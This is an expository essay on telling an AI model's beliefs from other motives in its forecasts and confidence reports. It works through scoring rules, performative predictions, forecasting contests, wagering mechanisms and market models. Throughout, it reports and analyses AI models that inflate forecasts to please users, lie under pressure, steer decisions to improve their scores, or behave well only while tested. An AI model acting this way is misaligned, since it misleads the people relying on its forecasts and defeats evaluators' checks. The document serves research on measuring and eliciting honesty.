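# Telling Beliefs from Other Motives in the Forecasts and Confidence Reports of AI Models

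## Beliefs, motives and the problem of reading a single report

People ask AI language models for forecasts, such as whether a project will finish on time or how likely a treatment is to work, and ask how confident the models are in their own answers. Most readers take the reply, a number or a phrase like "fairly likely", as the model's best estimate from the evidence. Often it is, but it can also reflect other influences, such as a tendency to agree with the person asking or to avoid answers that a tester would mark down, and the reply looks the same either way. Weather forecasters, statisticians and economists faced this problem with human experts long before language models existed, and many of the tools for dealing with it come from them.

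Suppose a founder describes a product to a model and asks how likely the launch is to succeed, and the model answers 80%. The plan, the market and the history of similar launches may support 80%. Or they may support only 60%, and a tendency to encourage the founder, which the model acquired in training, may have added the other twenty points. The difference matters to a founder deciding whether to hire ten people before launch day. The founder can't tell from the reply which explanation is right, and the reasons given with the number don't help much, since a model that tends to encourage can produce encouraging reasons too.

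A model's *report* is the forecast, probability or confidence it states when asked. Its *belief* is the degree of confidence that best accounts for its answers and choices about the question, whatever form that confidence takes inside the model. A *motive* is any influence on the report other than the evidence on the question. *Noise* is random variation in the report when the same question is asked again. A model picks its words partly by chance, so a founder who asks again might get 76% or 83%.

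Some of that variation comes from the model's reasoning, not just its word choice. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half the spread in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write before answering. Averaging twenty answers removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a motive, which pushes every answer in the same direction.

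Belief and motive are easiest to compare on a scale where they add. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A customer trial whose result is twice as likely if the launch is going to succeed as if it is going to fail adds ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the starting point. A simple picture of a report is then:

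log-odds of report = log-odds of belief + motive + noise

A belief of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, and a report of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Ignoring noise, the pull toward encouragement would have to be 0.98. Real evidence 2.7 times as likely before a success as before a failure would raise the founder's log-odds by the same amount. The equation is a simplification, because a real motive need not shift every belief equally. For example, a model might inflate its answer only when the honest one would disappoint.

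### What counts as a motive

A model can have a motive, as defined here, without scheming. Developers train language models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted approval. If the people comparing answers like to hear that they are right, training rewards agreement. The result is *sycophancy*, a shift toward what the user thinks or wants by more than the evidence in the user's words warrants. It can arise without any person or model planning it.

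Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. If, among the answers the model could already give, those that endorse the belief earn more reward on average than those that correct it, even light training toward the reward increases agreement. Under heavier training, a few very highly rewarded answers can dominate, and the average is no longer a reliable guide. The size of the shift also depends on how much the model wavered between endorsing and correcting the belief before training. If it almost always corrected the user, there is very little agreement to amplify. This is probably a problem for forecasts, because people ask for them on questions where the answer could go either way.

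OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, who liked the new version. But a trial that measured whether users liked the model was unlikely to reveal that it was trying too hard to please them.

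None of this rules out more calculating motives. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish these from learned reflexes using the examples of a dog and a poker player. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has perhaps learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards. Either kind of motive could produce the founder's extra twenty points, but the difference matters to an evaluator. A plain behavioural test will usually reveal a reflex, while a model that bends its reports for their effect might also notice the test and behave well until it ends.

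Researchers disagree about whether AI models have beliefs that a motive could distort. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that a language model contains any beliefs and argues that the intelligence lies in people's interpretation of its output. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and treats the question as largely empirical. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used only social pressure and general doubt to talk models out of commitments as basic as 2 + 2 = 4. This gives the sceptics some support, but the paper does not conclude that models lack beliefs altogether.

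The working definition of belief does not depend on most of this. It requires only that a single degree of confidence predict a model's answers and choices reasonably well, as Smolin and Wilder found it did for the most capable models they tested.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A report that is good in one way may be bad in another. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's own judgement, match the weather, or benefit the people who act on it. For AI models, it helps to distinguish four properties: accuracy, honesty, calibration and informativeness.

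*Accuracy* is how close a report is to what happened. If the founder's launch succeeds, 80% was a more accurate report than 60%, even if the model believed 60% and added the rest to flatter the founder. *Honesty* is agreement between the report and the model's belief, so the 80% report was accurate but dishonest. A model that relies on an outdated market survey and both believes and reports 90% is honest, but its report is badly wrong if the launch fails.

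*Calibration* is a property of a set of reports. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the launches it puts at 70% should succeed. Suppose that three launches in ten succeed overall. A model that answers "30%" to every founder is then perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless to anyone who already knows the overall rate. An *informative* report changes what a well-informed reader should think about the question, and a biased report can still be informative. Suppose a model adds 0.98 to the log-odds of every belief, so that it reports 80% when it believes 60%, and 53% when it believes 30%. Its reports are dishonest and poorly calibrated, but a reader who knows about the addition can subtract it and recover the model's beliefs.

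Accuracy and honesty have diverged in measurements of real models as well as in invented cases. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 test cases, each with a prompt that pressured a model to state something false and a set of neutral questions about the same fact. If the model answered the neutral questions consistently, they treated that answer as its belief, and they counted a lie when its answer under pressure contradicted it. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are out of date. The method also assumes that answers to neutral questions are free of other motives, which is plausible for a question about a poverty statistic but less so for one about a founder's prospects.

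### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that a forecaster who knew the grading system might find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he called choosing forecasts this way "hedging" or "playing the system", and he proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to do it.

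For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score in its usual modern form is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large.) Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance is 0.7 and reports 0.7. With probability 0.7 the event happens and costs 0.3² = 0.09; with probability 0.3 it fails to happen and costs 0.7² = 0.49. The expected cost is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Now let the forecaster report 0.9 on the same belief. The expected cost becomes 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a forecaster with belief b who reports r expects to pay

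b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The first term comes from uncertainty about the event, and no choice of report can lower it. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than the belief, and it is zero only when r equals b.

A rule with this feature is a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule trains people, or models, to report more certainty than they have.

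The Brier score also rewards informativeness. Brier gave an example of ten actual rain forecasts from a period when it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have matched the overall frequency exactly and scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts told wet periods from dry ones fairly well and scored 0.19.

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best choice only if nothing else the forecaster values depends on the report or the event. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that an expert's other stakes in the event can push the stated probability away from the believed one, even under a proper rule. A small incentive can be enough. If a model believes 0.6 but tells the founder 0.8, its expected Brier penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.28, so any reward for encouragement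 worth more than 0.04 on the same scale makes the inflated number the better choice. In ordinary conversation, no one scores the forecast.

### One number, two unknowns

The founder has one observation and two unknowns. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Different combinations of the unknowns produce exactly the same data, so the founder cannot tell from the data which combination is correct. If we ignore noise, every row below produces a report of 80%.

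| Belief | Motive, in log-odds | A story that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.98 | Training rewarded encouragement |
| 80% | 0 | The report follows the evidence |
| 90% | −0.81 | Training penalised confident mistakes |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that for a closely related problem, no amount of observation is enough by itself. They imagined an observer who knows everything a person would do in every situation, but doesn't know the person's goals or how the person turns goals into actions, with all the biases involved. Any set of goals fits the behaviour, given a suitable account of the biases. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because for any sensible account there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently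 fails to get it. To choose between them, the observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

People already have such an assumption for animals. They assume a hungry dog wants food, so they can infer from its movements where it believes the food is. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, so an observer has to work out both. Each way of resolving the founder's difficulty therefore requires its own assumption.

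An evaluator can vary the motive while keeping the evidence fixed. For example, the same business plan could be submitted by a stranger, or by an investor looking for a reason to decline. If the model's report drops from 80% to 60%, the change of audience caused the difference, provided that the asker's identity is not itself evidence and that the new wording did not change the model's belief. The second condition may not hold, because Smith and colleagues found prompts that seemed to change what a model believed, even though the obvious interpretation was that they had made it lie. The comparison also can't detect a motive that shifts the report equally for every audience.

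A model's choices can also be used to check its report. If a model reports 80% but turns down a bet worth taking at any probability above 65%, the founder has reason to doubt the 80%. This check works to the extent that the motive distorts the choice less than the report. In a chat window the choice is only more text, so the motive may distort both equally.

Outcomes are harder to dispute but slow to arrive. One successful launch fits a belief of 60% nearly as well as a belief of 80%. If the model reports 80% for each of fifty launches and only thirty succeed, the founder can start reading its 80% as 60%. This corrects the number but doesn't explain why it was too high, because a model that honestly reported overoptimistic beliefs would leave the same record as one that held accurate beliefs and inflated its reports to please the founder.

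The remaining option is to examine the values a network computes while producing an answer and look for a signal that tracks the model's belief even when its report does not match that belief. To confirm that they have found such a signal, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model believes.

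## How outside stakes bend a forecast

A reward for encouragement doesn't have to be all or nothing. Suppose a model's forecast of the founder's launch earns a Brier penalty, and the model also gains in proportion to the number it gives, because pleased founders rate it more highly. If the model believes p and reports r, its expected loss after subtracting the gain is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)² − kr

Here k is what the model would gain by moving its report from 0 to 1, in the same units as the penalty. As the report rises, the penalty grows at the rate 2(r − p) and the gain at the rate k. The best report is where the two rates are equal:

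r = p + k/2

With a belief of 0.6 and a k of 0.2, the model reports 0.7.

The model gains very little by inflating its report. Its net loss would be 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 with an honest report and is 0.25 − 0.14 = 0.11 with the inflated one. In general, the report shifts by k/2, but the net loss falls by only k²/4. The Brier penalty rises very little for reports close to the belief, so even a weak stake will move the report a little.

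Making the score matter more reduces the shift. If the Brier penalty counts ten times as much, the same stake moves the report by one point instead of ten. With no score at all, the best report is 1 whatever the model believes, and a founder who understood this would ignore it. (Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and that no one can check *cheap talk*.)

### Reversing the stake

Now suppose the person asking is an investor who hopes to hear a reason to decline, so the model gains from reporting a low number. The sign of k changes, and the best report is p − k/2, or 0.5. The average of the two reports, 0.7 and 0.5, is 0.6, which is the model's belief. The difference between them is 0.2, or k, so the evaluator also learns how large the stake was.

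This correction works only if the stakes are equally strong in both directions. If the pull upward is 0.2 and the pull downward only 0.1, the reports are 0.70 and 0.55, and their average is 0.625. As with any change of audience, the model must also hold the same belief both times. Averaging doesn't remove a motive that stays the same when the stakes reverse. A habit of optimism that adds five points to every forecast, for example, would raise the average from 0.60 to 0.65. The correction can also fail for beliefs near the ends of the scale, because a report can't go below 0 or above 1. A model that believes 0.95 would report 1 and 0.85, which average 0.925.

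Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the same belief and stakes produce reports of about 0.646 and 0.551. Their average is 0.598, so the error is small. The shape of the stake matters much more than the scoring rule, because many real stakes don't grow smoothly with the reported probability.

### Experts who care about the decision

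Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied experts who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it, so the forecaster cares only about which side of the threshold the forecast falls on.

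Suppose the threshold is 50% and the booking is worth 0.05 to the forecaster on the Brier scale. A forecaster who believes 40% can secure the booking by reporting just over 50%, which raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.25, less than the booking is worth. For a forecaster who believes 20%, the same report would add 0.09 to the expected penalty, more than the booking is worth. Everyone with a belief between about 28% and 50% therefore reports just over 50%, and everyone else reports their actual belief. Averaging with a reversed stake fails here, because a forecaster who believed 40% and had an interest in the park would report 40%, making the average 45%.

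Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*. The mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor rents the hall, the forecaster loses 0.05 from the score and gains 0.05 from the booking, so the two cancel and only accuracy affects the total. Boutilier proved that every rule that makes honesty the best policy in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's own gain. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold in advance, only announce the score and promise to make the right deduction once the decision is known. Experts who are free to refuse may need a larger payment overall, since the deduction can leave them worse off than if they had stayed silent.

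The rule requires the mayor to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows the value of each decision only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster may still gain by misreporting, but by at most 2δ. The worst case occurs when the mayor underestimates the forecaster's gain from the tempting decision and overestimates the gain from the honest one. If the mayor uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ. Under the Brier rule, a misreport of size d lowers the forecaster's expected score by d², so with this lower limit and a δ of 0.01, the forecast will always be within ten percentage points of the forecaster's belief.

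The mayor's own loss is smaller than it might seem, because a misreport does harm only if it moves the forecast across the threshold, and close to the threshold the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. Boutilier therefore suggests making the penalties steepest around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

This seems hard to apply directly to a language model, because no one has a list of what a model gains, in Brier points, from each decision its user might make. The bounds are still useful if an evaluator can justify some range for the stake, and they show how narrow that range has to be.

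### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecaster with no outside stake can still have a reason to misreport if the forecast affects the event. Suppose the founder is raising money from the public and posts the model's forecast on the campaign page. Backers prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a forecast of r makes the probability of success 0.3 + 0.6r.

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here that requires r = 0.3 + 0.6r, which gives r = 0.75. The expected Brier loss of a report r is 0.3 − 0.2r², which falls steadily as r rises from 0 to 1.

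| Report | Resulting probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A forecaster who wants the best score reports 1, even though the campaign will then fail one time in ten. That report is too high, but it makes the outcome more predictable, and the Brier rule rewards predictable outcomes.

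*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the normal case for "performative" predictions, meaning those that influence what they predict. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, and under mild assumptions about how the world might respond, the probability that the best-scoring report is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. As with the small exaggerations above, a small misreport near the self-consistent forecast barely lowers the score, while a small push toward a more predictable outcome raises it by more.

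They also calculated how large the error can be. With the Brier rule and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. If moving the forecast from 0 to 1 would shift the event's probability by 20 points, the report can be wrong by up to ten points. Weaker influence doesn't always mean a smaller gap. If the campaign's response had a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.6, with the same self-consistent forecast of 0.75, the highest-scoring report would be about 0.94 and the true probability 0.81, a gap of 13 points compared with ten in the original example.

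A better scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best report as close as one likes to the probability that results from it, provided that the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit. But all such rules reward accuracy vastly more in some parts of the probability scale than in others. A human expert might stand to win millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and a model trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error, and when the influence is small, the smallest error that anyone can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence.

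Changing what the forecaster optimises works better. The problem arises when the forecaster chooses a report partly for its effect on the world. Suppose training instead treats the last observed probability as fixed and rewards the forecaster only for matching it. If the first report is 0.5, the campaign succeeds 60% of the time, so the next report is 0.6. The following reports are 0.66 and 0.696, and the sequence settles at 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

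*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways the problem could return even when a developer trains a model only on past events. The model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep the models that score best after deployment, and those could be the ones that influence events. Or the model might behave differently once it can tell that its forecasts affect events. Hudson presents these as possibilities, not as observations of deployed models.

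Self-consistency also does not determine which forecast people should want. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers who withdraw their money if that probability is high. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. An honest forecaster could give any of the three, but the bank's customers would have a strong preference among them.

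### What an audit can do

Another possibility is to check on the forecaster directly, as a regulator might do by demanding a bank's internal documents. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added an audit to the scoring rule, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the honest forecast. The campaign example is a case of his model, so it can show what the audit achieves. Let the expected audit penalty be λ times the squared distance from 0.75. The best report is then

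r = 0.75 + 0.15/(λ − 0.2)

as long as λ is above 0.2 and the result is no more than 1. With λ at 0.8, the forecaster still reports 1. At 1.7 the report falls to 0.85, and it takes a λ of about 15 to bring it down to 0.76. It never reaches 0.75. Chan proved that this holds for every strictly proper scoring rule and every finite audit cost, unless the honest forecast happens to be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The direction of the error depends on how people respond to the forecast. Chan also considered events that confident forecasts make less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who looks sure to win stay at home. In that case forecasters do best by moving toward 50%, not away from it. So an evaluator who doesn't know how people will respond to a forecast can't tell which way to correct it.

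Chan's own solution is to drop the score and pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens. The forecaster then faces only the audit, and its best policy is to forecast honestly because that passes the audit. But the auditor has to know roughly what an honest forecast would have been, and often a wrong forecast looks just as plausible as the right one. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. For a model, the nearest equivalent would probably be a training penalty, and computing it would require an independent way to find out what the model believed.

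### One forecast for each possible decision

If a forecast affects the world only through a decision, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. The founder might ask, "How likely is success if we launch in spring, and how likely if we wait until autumn?" Neither answer depends on how the founder reacts to the forecast, because each question already specifies the launch date.

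When a decision depends on forecasts, a forecaster can improve its expected score by manipulating the decision. Suppose the true chances of success are 50% in spring and 25% in autumn, and the founder will launch in whichever season has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends the founder to spring and expects a Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for spring and 25% for autumn sends the founder to autumn and expects a loss of 0.1875, because failure in autumn is easier to predict. No one scores the false spring forecast, because the spring launch never happens.

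Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and giving each its own proper score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the founder to an easier question, because that raises everyone's score equally. Lying is also risky. Suppose two forecasters both believe 50% for spring, but one says 20% and the other honestly says 50%. If the founder acts on the more favourable forecast and launches in spring, the liar expects a loss of 0.34 and its rival a loss of 0.25, which puts the liar 0.09 behind. Hudson proved that, in any equilibrium of this game, the founder takes the best option and every forecaster reports honestly about it. Among rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring has that property.

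The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Hudson's experiment relaxed this assumption slightly in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network trained in the ordinary way, with credit for its effect on the decision, learned to steer the decision. Its forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions. Networks trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures, and zero-sum training also reduced steering in a network that had already learned it. A world this small provides little evidence about language models, but the result suggests that the mechanism can still work when forecasters disagree slightly.

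Joint scoring removes only the motive that scoring creates. A forecaster's report doesn't affect its rivals' scores, so subtracting those scores doesn't change its best report. If two models have both learned to encourage founders, each still reports p + k/2. Their scores relative to each other are zero, and the founder sees both agree on an inflated number.

It is harder to keep a single forecaster honest. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that ordinary scoring rules generally fail when forecasts influence which option someone takes, even if each option's true probability stays fixed. They propose two ways to address this problem.

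One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a small bonus based on a proper score. Suppose the founder values success at 1 and failure at 0, and pays that value plus 0.2 times an accuracy score between 0 and 1 (one minus the Brier loss). An honest forecaster then expects to earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one who steers the founder to autumn expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125, or about 0.41. The accuracy bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, or it could tempt the forecaster to steer again. The founder therefore has to state what a good outcome is worth and know that the options differ in value by at least a certain amount. The forecaster also gains a stake in the founder's success, which is fine if the payment measures success correctly.

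The other repair removes the reward for predictability. All the manipulation above works by reducing the part of the Brier loss that comes from uncertainty about the event. If several similar cases follow the same forecast, the evaluator can estimate the other part, the squared error, on its own. Suppose a model says 60% for ten comparable launches and four succeed. The squared gap between 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.04. By Boeken and colleagues' estimate, chance alone would produce an average squared gap of 0.4 × 0.6 / 9, or about 0.027. Subtracting that leaves an estimated squared error of about 0.013. This also fixes the fundraising example, because a report of 1 now has an expected error of 0.01 and the self-consistent report has none.

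The method needs at least two outcomes for each option taken, so a founder with only one launch can't use it. It also gives the forecaster no reason to be honest about options that no one takes. If the founder doesn't launch in spring, a false forecast of 20% for spring has no effect on the forecaster's reward.

### Contests and wagers

People often compare forecasters by ranking them, and a prize for the top rank can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two forecasters believe that an event has probabilities of 80% and 90%, and whoever has the better Brier score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. If they report 91% instead, they win if the event happens, which they believe has an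 80% chance.

The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games explained that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues point out that when entrants do this, the organisers get forecasts designed to win rather than to be accurate, and the entrants put effort into modelling each other that they could have put into the question.

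A contest that picks its winner without any randomness provably cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. A lottery can. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which rises or falls with the difference between that forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores. With two forecasters, for example, one who believes an event is 80% likely expects a 50.5% chance of winning from reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance from reporting 95%. The lottery encourages honesty but is not very good at finding the best forecaster, who may win only slightly more often than anyone else. It works better to run a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, this version almost always picks the most accurate forecaster.

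A developer who trains several models and releases the one at the top of a forecasting leaderboard is also running a contest, which can select for overconfidence even if no model is trying to win. If some of the models are overconfident by accident, one of them may come first through luck, particularly when the leaderboard has few questions. Coming first on a leaderboard based on the Brier score is therefore not enough to show that a model reports its beliefs.

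*Wagering mechanisms* avoid the single prize. Each forecaster gives a probability and also stakes an amount on doing better than the others. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed one for combining the answers of several language models. A model that wagers w receives

w × (own score − benchmark from the other models − cw)

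where the constant c discourages large wagers. The benchmark doesn't depend on the model's own report, so for any positive wager an honest probability gives the best expected payout. The best wager is the model's expected advantage over the benchmark divided by 2c, or zero if it expects to do worse. The mechanism then averages the forecasts using the wagers as weights, so that models with more to contribute have more influence.

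In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, and only one copy, chosen at random each time, saw the relevant abstract. A plain average of the four gave 72% correct answers, weighting them by how confident each one seemed gave 79%, and weighting them by their wagers gave 87%, about as good as a central system with access to every model's internal state. On a set of artificial forecasting problems, where evidence often made the informed model *less* certain, weighting by confidence did worse than a plain average, but the wagers still showed which model had the evidence.

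An outside stake would distort these forecasts too, and more easily when the wager is small. With a wager of 0.1, the score counts for a tenth as much, so a stake of only 0.02 moves the best report by ten percentage points. Small wagers also carry little weight in the average, which limits the effect on the combined forecast, but a model with a stake in that forecast could wager more than its advantage justified.

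### Whether a promised score moves a model

This theory describes a reporter that chooses whichever report earns the most reward. Training can produce something like that, because a score used in training changes the model's parameters whether or not the model represents the score as a goal. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers already train language models to predict text with a penalty equivalent to the logarithmic scoring rule. That penalty trains a model to predict the next word well, which is different from training it to state its honest probability when a founder asks about a launch.

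Adding the sentence "Your forecast will be graded by the Brier rule" to a prompt changes no parameters and pays nothing. If a model says 80% without the sentence and 65% with it, the promised score may have caused the change. But the model may just be imitating the cautious forecasts that probably tend to appear near text about forecasting scores. If the number doesn't change, the model may have been honest all along or may have ignored the promise. The wagering experiment doesn't settle whether stakes change a model's forecasts either. Luo and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained only small added networks that set the wagers, so the models' own forecasts would have been the same without payouts.

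The formula for the best report can be used to test whether a model trades a promised gain against a promised Brier penalty. If it does, a k of 0.2 should raise its report by ten points, doubling k should raise it by twenty, and making the score count ten times as much should reduce the shift to a tenth. A model that adds the same ten points for every value of k is reacting to the mention of a reward, not its size. Averaging its answers under opposite promises could still recover its belief, but only if the model shifts its report equally in both directions, and an evaluator can confirm that only on questions where the model's belief is already known.

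## How markets tell informed trades from other trades

An evaluator can correct a forecast for an outside stake only by knowing something about the stake, such as its size or direction. In financial markets, by contrast, a *market maker* (a person or firm that quotes prices and trades with anyone who accepts them) rarely knows why a particular customer is trading, but still has to judge from the orders what a contract is worth.

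Suppose a market maker deals in a contract that pays $1 if the founder's launch succeeds and nothing if it fails. An employee who has seen the early sales figures might buy it. The owner of a rival firm might buy it to offset the business they would lose if the launch succeeded, and a fan of the product might buy it because they enjoy betting. Somebody who bought the contract last month and now needs cash might sell. Only the employee's order contains evidence about the launch, but the market maker can't tell which order that is when it arrives.

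The market maker tends to lose to the employee, who buys only when the price is too low. Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. A market maker can cover these losses by charging everyone a little more, as long as enough customers trade for other reasons.

### What one order is worth

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that better-informed customers are enough to create a gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices, even if the market maker expects no profit. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) describes the standard set-up, in which customers arrive at random from a population with a fixed share of informed traders, and the market maker sets prices that give it zero expected profit on each trade.

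Say the launch has a 50% chance of success. Of the customers, 30% know how it will turn out, and the other 70% buy or sell with equal probability. If the launch is going to succeed, all the informed customers buy and so do half of the rest, so the chance that the next order is a buy is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. If it is going to fail, only uninformed customers buy, and the chance is 0.35. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success after a buy is

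0.5 × 0.65 / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.65

After a sell order, the probability is 0.35. The market maker therefore sells the contract for 65 cents and buys it for 35 cents, so each price already accounts for the information in the order.

The market maker breaks even at these prices. Of every 100 buyers, 30 are informed, and each pays 65 cents for a contract that will pay $1, so the market maker loses $10.50 to them in total. The other 70 pay 65 cents each for a contract worth 50 cents on average, so the market maker gains $10.50 from them.

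Each buy multiplies the odds of success by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, which adds 0.62 to the log-odds. A second buy in a row takes the estimate to 78% and a third to 86%, while a buy followed by a sell returns it to 50%. To make these updates, the market maker needs to know only how much more likely each order is if the launch will succeed than if it will fail, not who placed it. If 5% of customers were informed instead of 30%, a buy would move the estimate from 50% to only 52.5%.

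Now suppose the uninformed customers are fans of the product and buy 80% of the time. The chance of a buy is then 0.86 if the launch will succeed and 0.56 if it will fail, so a buy multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 and moves the estimate to 61%. The chance of a sell is 0.14 if the launch will succeed and 0.44 if it will fail, so a sell divides the odds by 3.1 and moves the estimate to 24%. When most people buy for reasons unrelated to the launch, a sell is much stronger evidence than a buy.

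### Price impact and one-sided trading

In practice nobody knows the share of informed customers, so economists estimate it from prices and orders. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a single insider who trades alongside people with no information, while market makers see only the total of everyone's orders. The price then moves in proportion to net buying:

price change = λ × (buys − sells)

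The number λ is the *price impact*. In the one-round version of the model, it is half the uncertainty about the contract's value divided by the typical size of uninformed trading, with both measured as standard deviations. The more people trade for reasons unrelated to the contract's value, the less a given amount of net buying reveals about that value.

Price impact depends on the size of the market as well as on what traders know. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, studied an online *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election, λ fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October. Many more people were trading by then, so each order made up a smaller part of the total, and the roughly fiftyfold drop probably doesn't mean that traders had become that much less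 informed.

A price can also jump because a large order has temporarily used up the available sellers. To separate this effect from information, economists use a method that Glosten and Harris introduced in 1988. It divides trading into short intervals and fits

price change = γ₁ × net buying + γ₂ × change in net buying since the last interval

Suppose γ₁ is 0.002 and γ₂ is 0.001, in log-odds per contract, and net buying rises from zero to 100 contracts for one interval and then returns to zero. The log-odds rise by 0.3 in the first interval and fall by 0.1 in the next, leaving a lasting rise of 0.2. Analysts usually treat the lasting part (γ₁) as information and the part that fades (γ₂) as temporary pressure.

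Other measures use the balance between buying and selling. *PIN*, the probability of informed trading, is based on the assumption that people with the same private news all trade in the same direction. Suppose that 40 uninformed people buy and 40 sell each day, and that on one day in five some traders get news and add 40 orders on one side. Informed orders then average 8 of the 88 orders a day, so PIN is about 9%. An analyst estimates PIN from how often orders are lopsided and by how much.

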